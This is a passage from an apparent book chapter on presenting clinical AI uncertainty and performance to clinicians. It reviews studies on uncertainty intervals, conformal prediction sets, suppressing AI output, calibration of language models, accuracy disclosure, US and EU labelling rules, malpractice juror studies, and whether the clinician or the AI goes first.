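Another is a patient unlike those in the training data. BASH-GN still returned 30.9% for the woman with the 24 cm neck, although its training data probably included few or no people with a neck that thin. A hospital's whole patient population can also differ from the training data. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, distinguish selection bias, where the development data come from a different population, from population drift, where the population changes over time.

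The developers' choices matter too, because two sensible teams can build different models from the same records. A random forest shows some of this variation, because its estimate is the average of the probabilities given by many decision trees. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) drew a simple interval from one standard deviation of the trees' probabilities below the average to one above it. If five trees give 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 55%, the average is 31% and the interval is about 15% to 47%.

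Such an interval can be too narrow. All the trees learn from the same patients, so if those patients differ from the ones in the clinic, the trees' estimates may be close together but wrong. A doctor who sees a range needs to know which kinds of uncertainty it includes.

### Intervals and dots

The most direct comparison of ways to draw a range comes from mental health care and concerns test scores, not AI. Frans, Hummelen and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error*, recruited 230 clinicians in the Netherlands and Norway, mostly psychologists and remedial educationalists. Each saw invented results from a screening test for personality problems. A test score contains measurement error, so a patient who scores 52 may have a true score above the cut-off of 60. The clinicians saw this error in five formats:

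- **Text.** A sentence gave the limits of the 95% interval.
- **Error bar.** A line showed the same interval.
- **Diamond plot.** A diamond shape marked the 68% and 95% intervals.
- **Violin plot.** The shape was widest where the true score was most likely to be.
- **Quantile dot plot.** Twenty dots, each standing for a 5% chance, were stacked along the scale, so four dots above the cut-off meant a 20% chance.

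For each score, the clinicians estimated the chance that the true value was above 60, then referred the patient to a specialised department or a general clinic. At the end, they ranked the formats by how easy they were to understand.

| Format | Typical overestimate of the chance (median) | Ranked most understandable | Ranked least understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 points | 30% | 19% |
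| Error bar | 7 points | 31% | 7% |
| Diamond plot | 8 points | 9% | 24% |
| Violin plot | 7 points | 10% | 24% |
| Quantile dot plot | 1 point | 20% | 26% |

Clinicians judged the chance significantly more accurately with the dots than with any other format, because they could count instead of judging a length or an area. Yet most preferred text or error bars, largely because these were familiar. Some found the text more exact and objective, although the limits it gives depend on an arbitrary choice of 95%.

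The dots did not improve referral decisions. About 72% were correct, with no clear difference between formats. Frans and colleagues suggest that the gains in accuracy were too small to matter and that the general clinic was the better choice in too many of the cases.

To decide where to refer a patient, clinicians also needed a threshold that none of the displays showed. In one scenario, the wait was 5 weeks for the specialised department and 30 weeks for the general clinic, and a patient sent to the wrong one had to wait for both. Referral to the specialised department gives the shorter expected wait if the chance that the patient needs it is above 5/(5 + 30), or 14%. A clinician who correctly read 16% from the dots still had to work out this threshold to know that the specialised department was the better choice.

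Dots could be more confusing for an AI's risk estimate, because they would show how likely different values of a probability are. Suppose Anna's estimate is 20%, with a range of 12% to 30%, and her threshold for a scan is 25% because she once reacted badly to the dye. About three of the 20 dots would lie above the threshold. A hurried doctor might read "3 of 20" as a 15% risk of a clot, especially if other screens use icon arrays, where each figure is a patient. The clinicians in this study could not make that mistake, because a test score isn't a probability.

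Ugwu and colleagues surveyed 42 nurses about how to present the output of an AI system that detects urinary tract infections using motion and door sensors in older people's homes. They tested the system on 117 days of data from eight homes. The nurses rated three plots, which showed the prediction alone, the simple interval from the random forest, and an interval from a method the researchers had developed. Reactions were mixed for the prediction alone and mostly negative for the simple interval. Most nurses agreed that the new interval was clear and trustworthy and could influence their decisions.

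The survey recorded the nurses' opinions, and they made no decisions about patients. Their answers may also reflect the width of the intervals, which averaged 20 percentage points for the new ones and 60 for the simple ones. One nurse wrote that a smaller range would make them more inclined to use the system for diagnosis, but a designer can't narrow an accurate range for that reason without understating the uncertainty.

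The method behind the new interval recodes "no infection" as 0.25 and "infection" as 0.75, and its guarantee is about covering the recoded label. A band from 65% to 85% therefore doesn't mean that the patient's risk lies between those values, though a nurse would probably read it that way. According to the published formula, the band depends only on whether the model's probability is above or below 50%, so days at 51% and 99% would get the same band.

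### A set of possible diagnoses

When several diagnoses are possible, software can show all those it can't rule out, such as "pneumonia or clot". Conformal prediction, a method from the 1990s, chooses this set so that it contains the right diagnosis for a chosen share of patients. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis a probability:

1. The developers train the model and set aside some other patients whose diagnoses they know. Suppose there are nine.
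2. For each of the nine, they record the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. From highest to lowest, these are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
3. They choose a coverage level, such as 80%, and multiply it by the number of patients plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth value in the list, 30%, becomes the cut-off.
4. For each new patient, the software shows every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

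If the model gives a new patient 50% for pneumonia, 35% for a clot and 15% for heart failure, the screen shows "pneumonia or clot". If it gives another patient 92% for pneumonia, the screen shows only "pneumonia". If the developers wanted 90% coverage, the cut-off would be the ninth value, 10%, and the first patient's set would contain all three diagnoses.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the probability the model gives their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, it is at or above the cut-off. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets are longer.

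But the guarantee holds on average over many patients. Bellotti and Zhao overstate it when they write that a patient whose set is {B, D} at 95% confidence has one of those diseases "with 95% probability". Suppose 900 patients have pneumonia and 100 have a clot. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 882 of the pneumonia patients but only 18 of the clot patients, overall coverage is still 90%. A doctor who reads "90%" beside a set that leaves out a clot could be badly misled.

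Sets of possible diagnoses can help patients with less common diseases, but they are less specific than a single answer. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a model that gave one answer was right for 89% of people overall but for only 53 of 513 with atypical parkinsonism, a group of disorders that resemble Parkinson's disease. Conformal sets included the right diagnosis for 503 of the 513. The sets contained 1.8 of the three possible labels on average, so the model often ruled out only one. A more cautious version included the right diagnosis for all 513, but its sets averaged 2.3 labels.

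A long set may still be useful if it leads to the right test. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, found that the set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. For one breast cancer, the set showed that the tumour's HER2 status, which affects treatment, was uncertain and needed further laboratory testing.

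Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. The guarantee holds however few patients developers set aside, as they often say, but only on average over many possible groups of set-aside patients. A hospital normally calibrates its software once and then uses it for months or years. If its few set-aside patients happened to be easy cases, the cut-off is too high and the software keeps leaving out correct diagnoses.

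Kladny and colleagues tested this on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90% coverage. When they calibrated with 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage. In theory, about 20% (0.85¹⁰) should, because the cut-off is the lowest of the 10 values, so coverage falls below 85% whenever all 10 come from the easiest 85% of cases. The problem disappeared with 200 images.

Two hundred cases can be hard to find for a rare disease, and a stricter limit requires more. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1% of severe cases, a developer would have to check 299 severe cases and find no errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method of this kind on medical images and could not certify a 1% limit in any of its three settings, because the data contained too few severe cases.

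All of this evidence is about whether the sets contain the right answer, not whether they help clinicians perform better. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 followed its wrong advice more often than those who saw one, and a stated guarantee could make a set even more persuasive.

### Uncertainty scores

A single uncertainty score beside the prediction takes up less space than a set. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) designed such a score in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. Their software compresses a patient's data into a few features, then rebuilds the original data from them. If it rebuilds the important parts badly, the patient probably differs from those in the training data, and the score is high.

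The software can also show which facts contribute most to the score. For a 71-year-old man whom the model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer, the entry "smoker: yes" contributed most. An oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much he smoked, not just a yes or no. An explanation like this can at least help clinicians decide what to find out next.

In one study, five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with a model's label and an uncertainty score. Six of the labels were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance on the model.

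Three of the six wrong labels had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who agreed with one of them may have been using the score as intended. The study can't show whether the scores reduced agreement with wrong labels, because the 12 responses include both kinds of error and nobody judged the images without scores.

When the experts then saw which parts of the image contributed to the score, their confidence tended to rise for correct labels and fall for wrong labels with high scores. For wrong labels with low scores, the effect was mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong label because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

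### Withholding the answer

In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), one radiologist interviewed about prostate cancer software complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". A designer can address this by hiding the answers that are most likely to mislead.

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, 2023) estimated what suppressing AI output would achieve. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans for ligament tears with and without AI, two weeks apart and in random order. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

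The researchers divided the model's outputs into nine ranges and displayed a confidence level for each, based on how often the AI had been right on earlier scans in that range. They also warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence answers. Even so, misleading answers were most common in a range with a displayed confidence of 25%, meaning that the AI was wrong about three times out of four. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed believed that the AI had misled them.

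The researchers then calculated how likely each output of the model was to correct a clinician's mistake and how likely it was to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Outputs between about 0.10 and 0.88 were more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a mistake, and 16 of the 200 scans had outputs in this range. To estimate the effect of hiding the AI's answer on those 16 scans, the researchers replaced the clinicians' answers with those the same clinicians had given without AI.

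| Among 8,000 readings | AI always shown | AI hidden for 16 scans (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI corrected a clinician's mistake | 833 | 806 |
| AI misled a clinician who had been right | 132 | 77 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Hiding some of the AI's answers would make it mislead clinicians 42% less often, but would raise accuracy only from 96.4% to 96.7%, because some of the hidden answers are useful.

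No clinician read scans with some of the AI's answers hidden, so the estimate assumes that clinicians would read those scans just as they did without AI. They might be more careful, because they see a missing answer as a sign of a difficult case, or less careful, because they have become used to the AI's help. The researchers also used the same readings to choose the range to hide and to estimate the benefit, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be elsewhere.

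Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also relied on simulation. Using emergency department records, they had a second model hide AI predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and wrote rules for how simulated clinicians would respond to the rest. Under one rule, clinicians changed their assessment only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they did. When the AI was better than the clinicians, clinicians who saw the remaining predictions did better than clinicians alone. This result depends on the rules, which real clinicians may not follow.

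*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding AI predictions from clinicians who were choosing treatments for invented patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. The researchers hid harmful predictions and told the clinicians that the AI had abstained on them. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had.

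Perhaps the clinicians took the missing AI result as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the readers of unmarked mammograms seem to have done. If so, "no AI result: assess this condition yourself" would be safer than a blank space, though telling clinicians that the AI had abstained was evidently not enough here. The experiment also assumed that software could identify the harmful predictions, whereas a real system would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones.

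### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can state how confident it is when asked, for example "I am 90% sure". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this figure is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That is a good reason to doubt the figure, but training could in principle make it match the model's actual record, so the figure needs testing.

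In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested and retrained two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The table shows their results for MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The gap is the average difference between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

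| Test | Accuracy before retraining | Gap, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (source of the retraining questions) | 71% | 15 → 18 points | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 45 → 10 points | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 24% | 66 → 18 points | 0.49 → 0.51 |

Before retraining, the model was right on about a quarter of the hardest questions, while its stated confidence averaged roughly 90%. Retraining made high confidence a good sign that an answer was right on questions like those the model had practised on. On the hardest questions, it reduced overconfidence, but confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a doctor would learn that the model is often wrong without being able to tell which answers are wrong.

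Using a larger model or rewording the prompt doesn't seem to be enough to fix poor calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models generally answered more medical image questions correctly, but their confidence was not correspondingly more reliable. Changing the wording of the prompt did not reliably improve calibration either.

Asking a language model to withhold doubtful answers has a similar problem. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators reviewed 49 medical questions that the researchers had altered and judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38. The model abstained on five of those 38, and on two others where a clinician could reasonably have answered.

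Much of this evidence comes from small models. The strongest current models may do better, but a hospital can't assume so, and confidence stated in words is not yet reliable enough to show to clinicians without a check on local cases. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a useful part of such a check, in which testers remove clinical details or the correct option from a question and see whether the model's stated confidence falls. If the model still states 90% confidence, the display shouldn't include that figure. For answers that pass, the display could replace the stated confidence with the model's record on similar cases ("answers like this one were right in 70 of 100 past cases"), as the knee MRI display did.

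## Telling clinicians how well the system performs

A statement such as "answers like this one were right in 70 of 100 past cases" gives a system's record on one kind of case. Software can also report the system's overall accuracy, its error rates at the chosen cut-off, or its training data and intended use. These facts are the same for every patient, so a doctor may read them only once, in a manual or a training session.

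### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Suppose software for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, or 90%, but does much worse on the 100 of those 1,000 patients who have old lung scars, which can look like pneumonia.

| Patients | Number | Software right | Doctor right without software |
|---|---|---|---|
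| No lung scars | 900 | 840 (93%) | 720 (80%) |
| Lung scars | 100 | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

A doctor who knows only the 90% figure has good reason to adopt every answer, and would then get 900 patients right. A doctor who also knows the 60% figure can ignore the software for patients with scars and get 920 right (840 without scars and 80 with them). In a specialist clinic where half the patients have scars, the same software would be right only about 77% of the time, which is worse than the doctor alone.

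Accuracy on similar patients is less certain because each group is smaller. If the 60% came from 10 patients with scars, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 88%.

Overall accuracy can also make useless software look good when a condition is rare. In Anna's emergency department, 73 of 1,000 patients have a clot. Software that never flags anyone would be right about the other 927, so its accuracy would be 93%. If Model A flags everyone in the middle and high groups, it catches 65 of the 73 clots, but its accuracy is only 86% because it also flags 135 people without a clot.

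Error rates at the cut-off show the difference. Besides sensitivity and specificity, developers can report two rates based on what the clinician sees, which is whether the system flagged the patient. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who don't have the condition, which is 135 of 200 (68%) for Model A. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who do have it, which is 8 of 800 (1%) for the same model. Both depend on the base rate, so a hospital needs to calculate them from its own patients.

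Clinicians most need a description of a model's training data and intended use when nobody has measured its error rate on patients like theirs. If developers trained and tested a model only on adults, for example, its measured accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do on a 12-year-old.

### Overall accuracy against accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options in one experiment. The participants were 272 US adults from an online research panel, not clinicians, and the task was not medical. Participants saw a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on 10 people, then judged 40 for pay, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

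One group had no AI. The other four saw the predictions of a model that was right for 32 of the 40 people, with different information about its performance:

- **Prediction only.** Participants learned nothing about how well the AI performs.
- **Overall accuracy.** Before starting, they read that the AI is right 80% of the time.
- **Confidence.** Each prediction came with the model's confidence in it.
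- **Accuracy on similar people.** Each prediction came with the 80% figure and a second one, such as "82.5%", for people like this one.

To get the second figure, the researchers trained another model to predict the AI's errors. This model grouped people by their characteristics, and the display showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose four of these cases because the confidence and similar-case figures were below 80%, which correctly suggested that the AI might be wrong, and four because the figures were misleadingly high. The last three columns of the table show the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to the group that saw only its prediction.

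| Information | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Participants did significantly better than the group without AI when they saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar people, but not when they saw only its overall accuracy. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens this evidence. In a direct comparison, participants who saw accuracy on similar people scored 1.9 percentage points higher than those who saw only overall accuracy. The reported spread of scores suggests a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to 5.3 points for that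 difference, so the two figures may have worked equally well.

The evidence is stronger on when people followed the AI. When participants saw a figure for each case, they followed the AI more often when it was right, and less often when it was wrong and the figure was low. A single "80%" for all cases can't have this effect, because it gives people no reason to treat one prediction differently from another. If it had any effect, it made people follow the AI slightly more often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

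*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), by the same team, applies these results to doctors. It describes overall accuracy as the most common kind of performance information in practice and recommends showing how the system performed on similar past cases. The evidence comes from the same experiment, in which 272 people guessed incomes and no physicians took part. The article describes the experiment as comparing five ways of communicating performance, but one of the five groups had no AI.

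The original results fit poorly with Wang's further claim that the similar-case figure was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In those cases, participants who saw the figure had almost twice the odds of following the AI as participants who saw no performance information. They followed it somewhat less than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence group scored highest overall.

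Only an experiment with doctors can show whether they would benefit from such figures as much as these participants did. Doctors might benefit less, because the participants learned the right answer within seconds, 50 times in a row, and could find out how far to trust a number on the screen. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never hear it. Doctors might also benefit more, since they know things about a patient that could explain why the AI does badly on a group.

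### Longer descriptions and tutorials

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of performance information on doctors. The Stanford team invited 10,000 US physicians in family and internal medicine and surveyed 420 between May 2023 and January 2024. Each physician read about Jess, a 33-year-old with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and an invented AI tool called MedAssist that advised for or against treatment.

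Some physicians read five sentences about the tool, covering how the hospital used it and which records it drew on. Others read ten, which also covered where its developers built and trained it, what data they used, and its AUC. The physicians then rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

The longer description raised agreement with "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.07). It hardly changed participants' agreement that MedAssist had improved their confidence or the patient's care. It had no detectable effect on whether they said they would prescribe a drug or refer Jess to a specialist. The description of QCancer had similarly little effect on GPs' referrals.

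These outcomes are ratings and stated intentions. The vignettes had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the extra sentences made anyone more accurate. Even a clear rise in confidence would not have shown that the description was useful, because everyone who read the longer version read about the same tool. Testing whether doctors use the information would require at least two tools, one with a good record and another with a bad record.

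A tutorial with worked examples may teach clinicians more than a few sentences would. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals (2024) tested two tutorials on 20 Dutch radiologists, including three trainees. The software looked for lung nodules on CT scans and estimated whether each one was cancer. Both tutorials used three scans to show an obvious cancer, some false alarms and some nodules the software had missed. In one version, the radiologists also answered questions and received corrections.

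The display's confidence ratings show why users might need a tutorial. It marked a "malignant" label as high confidence when 38% of such labels were right, and a "benign" label as low confidence when 94% were right. Most nodules are harmless, so a benign label is much more likely to be right than a malignant one. A radiologist who saw only the words "high confidence" could easily misunderstand them.

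After the tutorial, the radiologists' average score on an 11-question test of what the software can and can't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6. Their trust in the software did not change, which seems reasonable, since they had just seen its failures as well as its successes. The extra questions made no clear difference. Using the software on seven more scans didn't improve the scores further.

We don't know whether the tutorials improved decisions, because every radiologist had one. Ewals found that the radiologists gave correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments before seeing the AI's output and in 100 afterwards, but this improvement might have happened without the tutorials. We also can't tell from this experiment whether a tutorial stops radiologists from acting on false alarms in healthy people, because all seven test scans came from patients with lung cancer.

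### Can doctors tell how good the AI is?

Doctors may not need performance figures if they can judge an AI by its output. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes a relevant experiment at Seoul National University. Twenty chest radiologists and 10 trainees read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups with equal performance, and everyone read the X-rays again with AI. One group's AI was trained on all the training images and the other's on only 10% of them. The readers didn't know that there were two AIs.

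With the better AI, readers' sensitivity for tumours rose from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%. Neither improved with the weaker AI. Readers changed their answers more often with the better AI, although nobody had told them it was good.

So the readers responded to the AI's quality to some extent, but they could have done this by judging each mark, without knowing how often the AI was wrong. A radiologist who looks again at a marked area will often see a tumour if it is there, and may recognise a harmless shadow for what it is.

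This sort of checking works best on the images where it is least needed.

| Difficulty of the X-ray | Better AI's accuracy | Weaker AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 85% | 45% |
| Hard | 39% | 28% |

A radiologist who judged the weaker AI by the easy images would think it almost as good as the stronger one, and might then rely on it for the intermediate images, where it was wrong more than half the time. One radiologist with 17 years' experience correctly marked a 3 cm cancer, then withdrew the mark because the weaker AI rated the X-ray as normal. A warning about the AI's record on intermediate images might have helped, but neither group received any accuracy figures.

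### Model Facts labels and disclosure rules

In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed the Model Facts label to show clinicians how well the models they use perform. It is a single page, similar to a medicine label, that states what the model predicts, for which patients and from what data, how well it did in tests, how to use it and when not to. The proposal did not include a test of whether the label improves decisions. The Stanford results suggest that the label could easily have little effect on busy doctors, though it might still help the people who decide whether a hospital should buy the tool.

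US rules have come close to requiring such a label. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic health record software has had to provide 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the regulator calls them the "AI model card" requirements.

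The requirement is about to end. On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule eliminates the model cards. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as much more modest than the December 2025 proposal. It removes 14 certification criteria instead of 34.

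The rule's text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists its aims as reducing burden and supporting innovation. Most of the rule takes effect in late December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the same facts, but small hospitals may have little power to insist.

Medical devices come under separate FDA rules. For software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions, they require labelling that describes the intended patients, the situations in which the device may fail, and the results of performance tests, broken down by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. The FDA also issues guidance, which is not binding. Its January 2025 draft on AI devices in general recommends describing the model's data, performance and limitations, and offers a model card as one format. Its guidance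 on decision support software that doesn't count as a device, revised in January 2026, recommends giving clinicians enough information to review the basis of a recommendation.

The EU AI Act has more demanding requirements, but they don't apply to medical devices yet. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment. Instructions for high-risk systems must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

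These American and European rules mainly cover documentation. A company could follow them all and still not display "right for 60% of patients with lung scars" when a radiologist opens such a patient's X-ray.

### Error rates and blame

Performance figures can also matter if a patient sues over a mistake. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about the legal consequences of overruling the software, and research on mock jurors suggests that this worry is justified.

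AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a study from May 2025 in which 1,334 people read about a radiologist who was being sued. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the participants were members of the public, as jurors would be. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI is wrong. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

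| AI result | Error rate disclosed | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | None | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | None | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it | 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants sided with the patient most often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. In the brain bleed case, disclosing that half of the AI's positive results are wrong removed this effect. With that disclosure, 48.8% of participants sided with the patient, which is not significantly different from the 56.3% without AI. In the cancer case, the disclosures lowered the share siding with the patient by only 6 or 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

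Both error rates happened to favour the radiologist. If half of an AI's positive results are wrong, it's reasonable to overrule some of them. If its negative results are almost always right, an abnormality that it also missed was probably hard to see. But if jurors heard that only 5% of the AI's positive results were wrong, they could well judge a radiologist who dismissed one more harshly than if they had heard no figure. The study didn't test this, so it doesn't show that disclosure protects doctors in general. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other.

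*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article on this research, put the 72.9% and 78.7% figures in the news again on 23 November 2026. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Bettelheim that fear of being sued may lead doctors to order extra scans and examinations, which cost money and worry patients. A doctor who thinks this way effectively lowers their decision threshold whenever the AI flags something, even if the flag is probably wrong. Bettelheim also reports that the American Medical Association is pressing for laws that would make AI companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The association called for this legislation within weeks of ONC's decision to drop a requirement of that kind.

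How the radiologist used the AI may also affect blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which 75% blamed a radiologist who had read the brain scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. A second reading may protect radiologists even when jurors hear no error rate, but Bettelheim questions whether doctors have time for it.

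## When the estimate appears and how much time it takes or saves

A second reading takes time, and so does every other step that software adds to a clinician's work. The cost depends partly on when the AI's output appears. The software can:

- show the output as soon as the clinician opens the case;
- hide it until the clinician has entered a provisional judgement;
- check the clinician's work in the background and interrupt only for a serious warning;
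- use it to decide which case a clinician reads next, or how many clinicians read it.

### Time per case, waiting time and workload

"The AI saves time" can mean that clinicians spend less time on each case, that patients wait less for results, or that staff spend fewer hours on all cases combined. One of these times can fall while another rises.

Suppose five scans are waiting for one radiologist, each takes 10 minutes to read, and Anna's is last in the queue.

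| Arrangement | Time per scan read | Anna's result | Average result | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 min | after 50 min | after 30 min | 50 min |
| AI moves Anna's scan to the front | 10 min | after 10 min | after 30 min | 50 min |
| The same, but checking the AI's output adds a minute per scan | 11 min | after 11 min | after 33 min | 55 min |
| AI reports two easy scans alone, and the harder three take longer | 12 min | after 36 min | after 14 min | 36 min |

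Moving Anna's scan to the front gets her a result 40 minutes sooner, but the other four patients each wait 10 minutes longer and the radiologist works just as long. In the third row, Anna still benefits although the time per scan and the workload both rise. In the last row, the radiologist spends 20% longer on each scan but 28% less time in total.

Most reader and vignette studies, including the CheXpert and AICare experiments, measure only time per case.

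### AI first or clinician first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two options in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those scoring at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight had to fill in the whole form before seeing it, and could then change their answers.

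The last two rows of the table cover only findings that experts tend to agree on, because the study's correct answers are most reliable for those findings.

| Measure | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
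| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists' agreement with the AI was strongest when they saw its output first. The red triangle seems to have caused much of this. Radiologists in the AI-first group reported 20% of the findings with scores just below 60 and 48% of those just above. The clinician-first group reported 25% and 40%. That group had given nearly all its answers before seeing any triangles, so its 15-point increase probably reflects differences between the findings in the two ranges. The increase in the AI-first group was about 13 percentage points larger, which is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

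Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's estimate revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was right on 94% of findings, more than either group of radiologists, so those who answered first would probably have done better if they had revised more. The form may have discouraged them, since reconsidering meant going back through 33 items.

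Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though the researchers had expected the extra step to slow people down. The radiologists varied so much in speed that the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 80 seconds either way, so answering first could still add more than a minute. The difference in agreement is also small and comes from very few people.

A later trial with doctors had slightly different results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first with their usual resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also wrote a comparison of its opinion with the physician's.

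| Measure | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 s | 688 s |

The clinician-first group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. Neither difference in the table is statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

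The AI may have been less useful as a second opinion because it had read the physician's answer. In a sample of cases, its three diagnoses matched all three of the physician's 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI went first. A physician would reasonably take such agreement as independent support, when the AI may only have repeated the physician's list. The software could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the AI has finished its analysis.

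### Half the time, the same accuracy

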